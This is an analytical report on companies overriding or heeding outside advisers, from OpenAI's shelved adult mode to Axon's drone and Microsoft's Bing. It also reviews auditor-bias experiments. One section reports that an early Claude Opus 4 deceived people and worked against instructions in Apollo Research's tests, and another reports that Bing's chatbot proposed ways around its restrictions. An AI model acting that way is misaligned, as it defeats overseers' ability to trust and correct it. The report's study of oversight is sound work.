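On February 27, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) credited the council with helping on a new feature that lets adults name a trusted person whom ChatGPT can notify if the user may need support. OpenAI was evidently still working with its advisers and using some of their advice. The post did not mention adult mode, but it disclosed that a California court had combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more.

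In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode again, this time without a date. It said it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* quotes the company as saying that "getting the experience right will take more time". The Journal's sources said internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed. OpenAI still intended to release the feature eventually.

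The Journal published its account of the council's objection later that month. On March 26, within weeks of the postponement, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely, citing people familiar with the matter, as Sriram of Reuters noted. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the newspaper that the project was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026). The company said it first wanted long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachments. When the news agency AFP asked for more, OpenAI said it had "nothing further to add" (The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026)).

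In early September, OpenAI still had no launch date for adult mode, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Simo, who had promised the first-quarter launch, went on medical leave in April and gave up her job in July because of a chronic illness, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports.

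OpenAI strengthened the separation between teenagers and adults in August by launching ChatGPT for Teens. The product is supposed to avoid romantic language and discourage emotional dependence. Those are the council's two concerns, although OpenAI may have had other reasons to address them, including lawsuits by bereaved families. Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested the product in October and found that its guardrails did not work as promised. Adult mode would have depended on the same ability to keep teenagers away from adult material, so the result supports the council's doubts about minors even though it comes from a different product.

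### Why OpenAI stopped

Only the hold and the wish for more research are on the record. The other explanations rest mostly on unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times and on outsiders' interpretations.

The council's objection cannot have been enough by itself, because OpenAI heard it in January and carried on, but it may have had a delayed effect. OpenAI said it needed research on emotional attachment, which is what the council had warned about. Investors, customers and regulators also learned from the Journal's story, in a memorable phrase, that the company's own experts unanimously opposed the product. If that publicity frightened investors, the advisers influenced the decision through the press. This is plausible, but no published account traces the connection.

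Staff objections have a similar weakness as an explanation. Employees asked whether the product suited a company whose stated mission is to benefit humanity, and employees had helped stop the 2024 proposals. But they had been objecting since the autumn, and it is not clear why they would have been more persuasive in March.

OpenAI had serious technical problems with adult mode. It had trained its models to avoid sexual material, and engineers found that harder to reverse than expected. *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (The Next Web, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that when engineers used training data with sexual content, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were difficult to filter out. Together with the age-check errors, this explains the delays well. It explains the indefinite hold less well, since a company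 that badly wanted the product could have kept working on both problems. They did make the product more expensive to finish, which would matter to anyone deciding whether it was worth finishing.

Two people told the Financial Times that some investors wondered why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that a scandal at Elon Musk's company xAI had spooked OpenAI's investors. xAI's chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of children and of real people without their consent.

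The upside might look small by a rough calculation. If adult mode persuaded another million people to pay $20 a month for ChatGPT, it would bring in $240 million a year, less than 2% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion. OpenAI has published no forecast of its own, and Altman may have expected much more, particularly if users also spent longer on the service.

The lawsuits raised the potential cost of adult mode. OpenAI faced at least eight claims that ChatGPT had contributed to a user's death, and more were coming. In the week of the halt, it listed these claims among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. One death after an erotic conversation could have cost the company far more in court and in lost business customers than a month of subscriptions would have earned. The US Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into how chatbots affect children and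 teenagers.

The turn towards business products explains the timing best. In the same week, OpenAI closed Sora, its app for making videos, and scaled back a shopping feature in ChatGPT to focus on coding tools and a single "super app" for work. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) quotes Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, who saw the halt first as "simply a pure business decision", much like the end of Sora. He added that it was a bad time to worry potential investors with legal or political uncertainty. Axios thought OpenAI was preparing to go public.

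That last suggestion has become a little less convincing since Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. If a listing had been the only obstacle, one might have expected adult mode to return once the listing was put off. But OpenAI still wanted to go public eventually and still needed private money, so investors' opinion of the product still mattered.

On this evidence, business reasons probably decided the matter. OpenAI was dropping other consumer projects too, and this one was technically troublesome, legally risky and not obviously lucrative. The advisers and staff may have helped convince people that it was dangerous, but how much they helped is unclear because nobody has published the relevant conversations inside OpenAI and with its investors.

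### Whether money distorted a commitment

OpenAI had promised its council a chance to advise and ask questions, but had expressly kept the decisions for itself. It had never said it would follow the council's advice or consult the council before announcing a product, so it did not break its promise when it told the council in January that adult mode would go ahead.

Critics could still argue that the consultation was for show. Altman announced the feature within hours of the council's public introduction, and by January the members were hearing about a decision that they showed little sign of being able to change. But OpenAI kept erotic images and audio out of the plan and delayed the launch twice, so its plans were not completely fixed. No source says the council was responsible for those choices. The charge would be much stronger if internal messages showed that executives had ruled out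 changing the plan before they asked for advice.

Altman had separately promised the public that erotica would be for verified adults only. Releasing it with an age check that passed 12% of minors as adults would have put that promise in serious doubt. But OpenAI never released it, and gave the unreliable check as one of its reasons for waiting.

The counterfactual test is whether the company would have made the same decision on the same evidence with much less money at stake. The answer differs between January and March. In January, OpenAI may well have gone ahead partly for the money. Altman had spoken of sexual content as a way to increase growth, and the company needed growth. But people at OpenAI had argued since at least 2024 that adults should be free to have sexual conversations with its models, and some of them might have wanted the feature even if it earned almost nothing. The two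 motives cannot be separated using the public record. An internal forecast of adult mode's earnings and the reasons executives gave each other for overruling the council would help a great deal.

The March decision to halt adult mode is easier to judge. The investors reportedly objected because the return was too small for the risk, which implies that a larger return would have made the risk more acceptable to them. It is hard to imagine them asking OpenAI to drop adult mode if it had promised to double the company's revenue, even with the same error rate and the same warnings from the council. Commercial incentives therefore probably did influence the halt, but they favoured the outcome the advisers wanted, as they sometimes do. OpenAI could also easily afford to lose the product.

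## Five other cases in which outside advisers warned a company

The council that objected to adult mode had little formal power, and OpenAI could do without the product. Other advisers have had stronger rights or have questioned things that mattered more to the company they advised. The two oldest of the five cases below, at DeepMind Health and the police supplier Axon, are the best documented because the advisers published their own accounts. Much of what is known about the disputes over Bing and ChatGPT's break reminders comes from press reports, which are harder to check.

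### DeepMind Health and its independent reviewers

Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Two years later DeepMind founded a health unit and appointed a panel of outsiders to watch over it. The unit's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses when a patient's blood tests suggested sudden kidney damage. Streams used a standard formula from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) rather than AI, but it needed patients' records, and many people disliked the idea of a Google company handling them.

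The panel had nine members and unusually strong rights. They signed no confidentiality agreements, could see anything except confidential patient data, and could hire their own experts at DeepMind's expense. Their chair, Huppert, recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that their only real obligation was to publish an annual report, and that the company had no say in what they wrote. In the first year they paid a security firm to examine everything from the app's code to the locks on the data centre, and published the firm's findings in full, including the flaws. When Huppert asked Microsoft's health business whether it would allow the same, it told him there was no need because it knew its software was secure.

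In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked where the unit's profits would eventually come from. The panel found no sign of a plan to sell patient data or use it for advertising, and the contracts it had read restricted what DeepMind could do with the data. But the company had not settled its business model, and the panel thought the public would suspect a hidden agenda until the company did so.

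The panel also asked whether Alphabet, which owns Google and DeepMind, could order the health unit to break its promises. A new chief executive might drop them too. Many of the promises went beyond what the law required, so no court would enforce them. The unit's website, for example, said that patient data would never be connected to Google accounts or services, yet a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud storage. The panel considered that storage secure, but it wanted the company to explain exactly what the promise covered. It recommended that DeepMind Health find ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

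The panel also raised the possibility that the data infrastructure that came with Streams could lead to "excessive monopoly power", as TechCrunch reported. But in the same passage the panel welcomed the unit's use of open standards, which would make it easier for hospitals to switch to another supplier, so the warning was milder than it sounded in the press.

Little immediate revenue was at stake, because hospitals were getting Streams essentially free for the first five years. The commercial value lay in what the product might become. The unit's head, King (2018), replied in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the priority so far had been to prove that the technology improved care and reduced costs, and that he would share a business model once it was further along. He pointed out that the contracts left hospitals in full control of their data. He did not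 address what Alphabet could order the unit to do.

Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google, and said Google's size and experience would help bring the app to doctors and nurses everywhere. Research Professional News reported that the move would also end the review panel. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel had been designed for a British entity and was unlikely to suit a global effort. According to Huppert, neither of the groups that inherited the unit's work has used an equivalent panel.

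Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that before the panel ended, members had questioned their access to information, the force of their recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google. Huppert says one cause of the complaint about access was that the reviewers were not bound by confidentiality, so DeepMind could not tell them about Alphabet-level matters restricted to people under a non-disclosure agreement. As a result, the reviewers knew least about the Alphabet level, where the panel's future would be decided.

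Google would probably have absorbed the team even if the panel had never mentioned the business model, because it had just hired a new head of health, David Feinberg, and wanted to sell or at least spread the app worldwide. So although the panel had predicted the problem almost exactly, that doesn't show that Google moved the unit to get rid of its critics. Money may still have mattered less directly. If Streams had been a small app with no prospect of growth, Google would have had much less reason to take it over, and the panel might have carried on. Nobody had to overrule the reviewers to end their oversight, because the company had promised it on behalf of a unit that no longer existed.

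### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon makes the Taser, an electric-shock weapon, and is the largest American supplier of police body cameras. It set up an ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers to advise it on AI products. In 2021 it told the board that it planned a Taser that could be mounted on a drone. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), written by nine former board members with a policing institute at New York University, gives the fullest account of what followed.

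The board spent more than a year on the idea and concentrated on the use it found most persuasive, which was a confrontation with an armed person whom the police might otherwise shoot. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers who cannot safely get that close often use a gun. The board designed a pilot programme that required a human to decide on every shot, a supervisor to unlock the weapon, and local legislators to approve its use.

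In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot, even assuming Axon adopted every safeguard. The minority thought a trial in a few cities was justified because American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. The majority doubted that police forces would keep to the rules. The United States has about 18,000 forces, of very uneven quality, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another. Members also worried that Axon's drone might prompt rivals to sell versions with fewer safeguards, and that competition might eventually push Axon to abandon its own.

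Before the board could explain its reasoning to the company, a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon (2022) announced that it had formally begun developing a Taser drone to stop mass shootings, with a finished system due in 2024. The company disclosed in its press release that most of the board had advised against proceeding, and said it had asked the board to look again in light of the recent shootings. But the board had never evaluated drones in schools. Its members had heard about the announcement only shortly beforehand and had pleaded with the company to hold back.

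Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, said he wanted to stop school shootings. He told the Associated Press that he was "catastrophically disappointed" that police in Uvalde had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). He was probably sincere, since he had described a Taser drone in a 2019 book, and the board's chair, law professor Barry Friedman, called the project "one of his dreams" (The Record, *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*).

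Smith also had a commercial interest in the drone. In the press release he suggested that a system to stop a shooter inside a building could cost no more than the equipment that protects buildings from fire. Sales to even a modest share of American schools would have been very large for a company that expected revenue of about $1.5 billion in 2023. How much Axon expected to earn from the drone is not known.

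Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on June 6. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always understood their role to be advisory and that Axon had rejected their advice before. But they could not accept that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives the board 13 members, and the Associated Press later counted eight resignations, but nine people signed the statement, which puts the board's size at 12.

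Axon paused the project the same day. Smith said he had meant to start a conversation and called it unfortunate that members had left before the company could hear or address their technical questions. Friedman asked why there had been any hurry when the drone was years away even on Axon's best timetable.

This case differs from adult mode because Axon had promised more. Friedman told a reporter that the board's operating principles required the company to consult it before announcing a plan like this one. Axon therefore publicly broke a commitment, but it is much less clear that it did so for money. Smith might well have announced the drone even if it had been worth almost nothing, since he had been arguing for it for at least three years and was reacting to a massacre. Conviction and haste explain the announcement better than revenue does. Still, his conviction is hard to separate completely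 from Axon's commercial interest, because a man who has spent his career selling Tasers is more likely than most people to see them as the solution.

The resignations led Axon only to pause its drone plans. In January 2023 the company described drones in schools as an idea, not a product, while Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone manufacturer, that July. By then Axon had replaced the board with a council led by one of its own executive vice presidents. The council's website carried no public reports, and Axon would not make council members available for interview.

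The Jubitz Family Foundation, an Axon shareholder that promotes nonviolent alternatives to conflict, also proposed ending the drone project, citing the risk of lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and harm to children. Axon replied that officers could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings. When The Markup asked about the analysis behind that figure, the company did not provide it.

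Axon has also partly reversed the board's best-known success. In 2019 the board persuaded the company to keep facial recognition off its body cameras. The Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reports that in December 2025 Axon began a trial in Edmonton, Canada, in which the cameras of about 50 officers would check faces against police lists of some 7,000 people. Smith called it early-stage research and said the technology had become significantly more accurate. Better accuracy would be a good reason to revisit the decision, because the board had objected that the software was unreliable. Friedman asked Axon to publish its evaluations, without which outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence changed or the company just no longer wanted to wait.

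### OpenAI's warning to Microsoft about Bing

In early 2023 Microsoft was preparing to add a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. That June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing. According to an account of the story published by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response centre, OpenAI suggested training the model further before launch. OpenAI reportedly expected the chatbot to give inaccurate or bizarre answers.

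Microsoft opened the Bing chatbot to a first group of users in February, and they soon got bizarre answers. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* describes answers that argued with people, proposed ways around the chatbot's own restrictions and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft said at the time that very long conversations could confuse the model. Neowin reports that the company quickly limited the length and number of chats and later relaxed the limits. The fix took little effort and only days, so a short delay might have spared Microsoft the worst of the embarrassment.

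Microsoft told investors at the launch that each percentage point it gained in the search advertising market would be worth about $2 billion in revenue. It had just agreed to increase its investment in OpenAI, reportedly by $10 billion, and was to receive 75% of OpenAI's revenue until it had recovered that sum. Some people at Microsoft also worried that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, would overshadow Bing.

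That last worry complicates OpenAI's role as a safety partner. ChatGPT and the new Bing competed for many of the same users, so OpenAI stood to gain from any delay to Bing's release. It also wanted to protect its model's reputation, which would suffer if the model misbehaved in another company's product. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and had reason not to annoy it. Given these mixed interests, the warning was not independent advice, though it was not obviously a competitor's manoeuvre either.

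The best reason to take OpenAI's warning seriously is that it proved right. However, the story came out about four months after the launch, when having foreseen the trouble made OpenAI look good. A message dated before February would show how specific and firm the warning was, including whether OpenAI asked its partner to wait until the model stopped threatening people or only said that more training would help.

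TheWrap's headline, *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing*, overstates the evidence, because Microsoft may have considered the warning and decided that a limited release was the quickest way to find the faults. Commercial pressure still seems the most likely explanation for its speed, given the stakes and the reported worry about ChatGPT. But the accounts mention no promise by Microsoft to wait for OpenAI's agreement, so they describe a company overriding a warning rather than distorting a commitment.

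### The study of heavy ChatGPT users

In March 2025, researchers published the results of a trial that OpenAI had run with the MIT Media Lab. The people who used ChatGPT most tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people. OpenAI then reportedly shelved for months a suggestion that ChatGPT remind users to take breaks, and some of its staff doubted the study's quality.

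The study had weaknesses that would justify some doubt. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but let them choose how long to talk beyond a short daily minimum, so the results on heavy use are correlations. Loneliness may have been a cause of long conversations rather than a result. The trial also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

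Those weaknesses would be a strong objection to a daily time limit, which would annoy many people for an uncertain benefit, but a weaker one to a reminder that the user can dismiss in a second. If there was a reasonable chance that heavy use harmed people, such a minor precaution could be worth taking before anyone had proved the harm.

The reminder's financial effect on OpenAI is hard to work out. Ending conversations early could make users less attached to ChatGPT and less likely to pay for it. But a subscriber pays the same monthly fee however long the conversations last, and OpenAI pays for the computing power each additional message uses. Counting only those fees and computing costs, a subscriber who logs off sooner is more profitable. OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to resist the reminder mainly if it cared about growth in daily use, as companies that need to raise money usually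 do.

OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025, four to five months after the study appeared. It said then that it judged ChatGPT by whether people got what they came for, not by how long they stayed. By then the press had reported several cases of users who became delusional during very long conversations, and those stories may have prompted the change as much as the research did.

Scientific doubt and commercial reluctance would both have produced the same delay. If OpenAI routinely approved features based on a correlation when they increased use, but demanded proof for one that might reduce it, then doubts about the study's quality were probably not the real reason for the delay. Records of whether anyone tested the reminder's effect on usage before shelving it would also help distinguish the two motives. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI had not promised to act on the study,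 so the delay broke no commitment even if the motive was commercial.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked Apollo Research to test an early version. In artificial situations designed to elicit such behavior, the model deceived people and worked against their instructions far more readily than Apollo considered acceptable. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even inside the company. Anthropic disclosed the advice in its system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its testing.

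Anthropic replied that the findings largely matched its own. It attributed much of the behaviour to a flaw that made the early version too willing to obey harmful instructions, and trained the model further to correct it. It also noted that the scenarios were extreme, and Apollo accepted that many of the model's schemes would probably have failed in practice. After testing the finished model, Anthropic concluded that the problem was mostly solved and released the model.

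Apollo had found the fault, but Anthropic itself certified the repair, and the system card contains no second assessment by Apollo of the version that was released. Apollo did include Claude Opus 4 in research on covert behaviour that it published with OpenAI the following September, but by then the model had been on sale for nearly four months.

A second round of tests might not have cost much. Based on the prospectus figures, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 was about $1.2 billion, or roughly $200 million a month. If the new model was going to raise that by a fifth and Apollo needed two weeks, the delay would have cost about $20 million in lost sales, with more at risk if a competitor launched first. The fifth and the two weeks are guesses, and Anthropic may have had reasons other than money for not waiting, such as confidence in its own tests or Apollo's availability.

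Anthropic never released the version to which Apollo objected, so it did not override its partner the way Microsoft did with Bing. It appears to have taken the advice seriously and fixed the fault, then judged for itself whether the repair was good enough. Its policy at the time committed it to seeking outside experts' input on dangerous capabilities, but not to having every repair retested. Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing such an unflattering recommendation, since it could have described the testing much more vaguely.

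### Why the known disputes are not a fair sample

Counting these cases would give a misleading estimate of how often companies ignore advice, because ignored advisers may resign or talk to reporters, while those who are heeded usually have no reason to. Axon's drone, for example, made news around the world. The company had also withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media after its board advised against it, but the members mention this only in part of one sentence of their resignation statement.

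Companies can seem to reject much more advice than they do if rejections are more likely than acceptances to become public. Suppose advisers raise 100 objections, and companies accept 80 and reject 20. If half of the rejections become public but only one in twenty of the acceptances does, people will hear about ten rejections and four acceptances. Companies will seem to reject about 71% of the advice when they reject 20%.

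The bias can also make companies seem to reject advice less often than they do. Companies like to announce the advice they took, and confidentiality terms in evaluators' contracts may keep rejections private. If companies publicised 24 of the 80 acceptances and only one rejection leaked, they would seem to reject advice 4% of the time. Nobody can correct the count without knowing how likely each kind of outcome is to become public.

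Reporters are also more likely to cover warnings that came true. Bing's strange behaviour gave them a reason to ask who had warned Microsoft about it. If Bing had worked well, they might never have covered OpenAI's warning. The known cases therefore probably make advisers look wiser, and more often ignored, than they are.

A complete record of advice and responses avoids much of this, and the DeepMind Health panel came close to producing one. Its 2018 report reviewed the main concerns it had raised a year earlier and described what the company had done about them. DeepMind Health had dealt with the security flaws, published new contracts with hospitals and appointed someone to oversee the handling of data. But it still had not clearly explained its relationship with Google, a gap the panel had also noted the year before. The company acted more quickly on technical and legal advice than on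 questions about its owner. This would be expected if advice is harder to follow the more closely it concerns the business, but the evidence comes from a single unit, and the questions about Google were also harder to answer. Huppert thought the panel had brought about several improvements, and that journalists, used to reading sanitised reviews, sometimes treated its criticisms as hints of something much worse.

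### The five cases side by side

The last column gives the explanation that best fits the public evidence in each case. The explanation for the break reminder is the least certain because little of that dispute is on record.

| Case | Stake | Partner's power | Outcome | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health, 2018 | Little immediate revenue; possible worldwide growth of Streams | Wide access and freedom to publish; no veto | Google absorbed the unit and the panel ended | A reorganisation to expand the product, with no sign that it was aimed at the panel |
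| Axon's Taser drone, 2022 | Possible sales to schools and police; amount unknown | Promised consultation; advice not binding | Axon announced the drone, nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project | The founder's conviction and haste, with a commercial interest on the same side |
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, 2023 | About $2 billion in revenue for each point of search advertising gained | Supplier of the model, with commercial interests of its own | Microsoft launched, then limited conversations | Pressure to launch quickly |
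| ChatGPT break reminders, 2025 | Possible loss of user engagement; some savings on computing | Joint research and publication | OpenAI reportedly shelved the idea for months, then introduced reminders | Unclear: doubts about the study, concern about engagement, or both |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Perhaps $20 million for two weeks' delay, on assumed figures | Access to an early version; advice not binding | Anthropic retrained the model and released it without a published retest by Apollo | Anthropic accepted the finding and trusted its own check of the repair |

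## How payment, access and secrecy affect what advisers say

In the disputes over adult mode, the Taser drone and Claude Opus 4, advisers objected and each company decided how to respond. Money can also influence the advice itself. An evaluator who fears losing a client may soften a warning or never look for the problem, and then the company has no objection to override. Outsiders would rarely notice, so the best evidence comes from experiments on auditors and other advisers in older fields.

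### From choosing an adviser to renewing the contract

AI developers largely decide what outside evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

The choice of evaluator can bias the advice even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five competent evaluators would estimate the chance of serious harm from a model at 0.6%, 0.9%, 1.5%, 2% and 3%, and the developer has promised not to release anything above 1%. If the developer knows roughly how strict each one is, it can hire one of the two whose estimates would fall below 1%. That evaluator gives a sincere opinion, but the public hears a figure well below the average of 1.6%.

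A narrow question can have the same effect. An evaluator asked whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon will not report that lonely users are becoming dependent on it. Kalkar and colleagues complain that plans for independent evaluation concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and neglect the everyday products built on them. There are good reasons to worry most about catastrophes, but a developer that sells mainly everyday products may also be more comfortable with questions about catastrophes than with questions about those products.

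Evaluators can only test the version of a model they receive. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the team that later became METR tested early versions of it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement from that time saying that the team would need the final version, and the chance to train it further, before anyone could reliably judge its dangerous abilities.

Testers also need time. If a model does something dangerous in one of every thousand attempts at a task, testers who can make 300 attempts have about a 26% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). With 3,000 attempts, the chance is about 95%. Computers can make many attempts at once, so time is usually scarcer for designing good tests and reading the results, but the effect is similar. A developer that allows three days instead of thirty may get a report of fewer problems without influencing anyone's opinion.

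A paid evaluator risks losing its fee, and even an unpaid one risks losing access to the unreleased models it needs for its work. The developer usually checks the evaluator's draft report for confidential material, which protects trade secrets and security but can also remove the detail that made a warning convincing. Afterwards the developer decides whether to invite the evaluator back, and the evaluator may have that decision in mind even if nobody mentions it.

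### The Gujarat audit experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must have an environmental audit every year. Under a system the state's High Court introduced in 1996, each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who measures its emissions in three seasons and sends the results to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed these terms for a random half of the factories in two regions and compared the two groups.

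Under the old system's safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report. But most of the factories were textile plants, where a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and factories typically paid about 24,000. Some auditors evidently reported samples they had not taken.

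The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010, of which 240 carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, and the auditors knew this might happen. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so the average stayed at 45,000.

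Under the old terms, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. Repeat checks found that 59% exceeded it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% in the repeat checks. A figure just inside the limit suits an auditor who hasn't taken a measurement, because it shows compliance without looking too good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

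The new terms reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, and the same firm was more likely to report a violation at a factory that had not chosen it. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's record of threatening closure or cutting off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was slight. The pollution estimate is less certain than the one for false reports because it depends partly on a few factories with extreme readings.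 When the researchers capped those readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and repeat checks together, and added the accuracy bonus a year later, so the 80% cut in false reports is the effect of the whole package and can't be credited to central payment alone. They doubted that some of the parts would work alone, because factories that could still choose their auditors would look for lenient ones whoever paid, and auditors whom nobody checked might keep the higher fee without reporting more accurately. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but that comparison was not randomised.

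The experiment's logic applies to AI better than its numbers do. An AI developer can look for a lenient evaluator, just as a factory can look for a lenient auditor. But the Gujarat auditors reported a physical quantity that someone else could measure again the following week. An AI evaluation's result depends on how skilfully the testers question the model, and two good teams may disagree. This leaves more room for lenient judgement and makes a repeat check less decisive. On the other hand, many Gujarat auditors seem to have invented their figures, and nobody has shown anything like that about the well-known AI evaluators. The factories also cleaned up because a regulator could shut them down, so more truthful reports on AI models might have less effect if no such regulator reads them.

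### Bias in advisers who are trying to be accurate

An auditor who reports emissions that nobody measured presumably knows the figures are false. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) investigated whether people also favour a client when they are trying to be fair.

Researchers gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors imagined that the company in the case had hired them, and half imagined working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The difference is modest, and the answers were hypothetical. But it appeared even though the auditors could gain nothing by pleasing an imaginary client, and even though several were nervous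 about their reputations because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal.

In a second experiment, 112 people played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated what the company was worth. A panel of experts had put it at $14 million, and agents could earn $3 by coming within $3 million of that figure. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents suspected that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

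The researchers also varied the agents' pay. Some received a fixed $9, some earned more if their client did well, and others hoped for up to $10 of future business from the client. None of this made a significant difference to the private estimates, and the researchers concluded that answering to a client had more influence than the money. This does not prove that money is harmless, because the experiment had only 56 agents in six groups and could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few dollars is also a poor stand-in for a contract that pays an organisation's staff.

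A third experiment paid every agent the same fixed fee and varied how well the agents knew their clients. The bias appeared again. It was somewhat smaller among agents who never met their clients, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The experiments are more relevant to a consultant who helps a developer design its safeguards and later judges whether they work than to an AI evaluator. An evaluator's job is to look for faults, whereas the agents in the experiments had first taken a client's side. Still, the results suggest that refusing a fee won't necessarily make an adviser impartial. Someone who works closely with a developer's staff for months may come to see the risks much as they do.

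### Why disclosure can fail

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that telling readers about the payments instead of ending them can make the advice worse. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in detail.

The 147 participants, all students, tried to value jars of coins. Some were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away and earned more for accurate answers. The others were advisers, who could examine the jar closely and then suggested a value to an estimator. In one version, the advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed high, but the estimator learned of this conflict in only one of those two versions.

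The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested $16.48, because people tended to underestimate the coins' value. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $20.16, and those whose conflict the estimators knew about suggested $24.16. Compared with what they privately recorded each jar was worth, advisers exaggerated by $3.32 on average when their conflict was undisclosed and by more than $7 when it was disclosed.

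Cain and colleagues proposed that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning. The same researchers later studied both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Disclosure could still have helped if the estimators had discounted the advice enough. They would have needed to subtract an extra $4 to be no worse off than before, and people generally subtract too little. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some also learned that the source of the suggestion wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

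Later laboratory studies of disclosure have produced mixed results. Some suggest that feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduce the harm. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues, however, that disclosure tends to work best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. It is much harder to discount the advice of a doctor who sincerely believes in a drug and also receives money from its maker.

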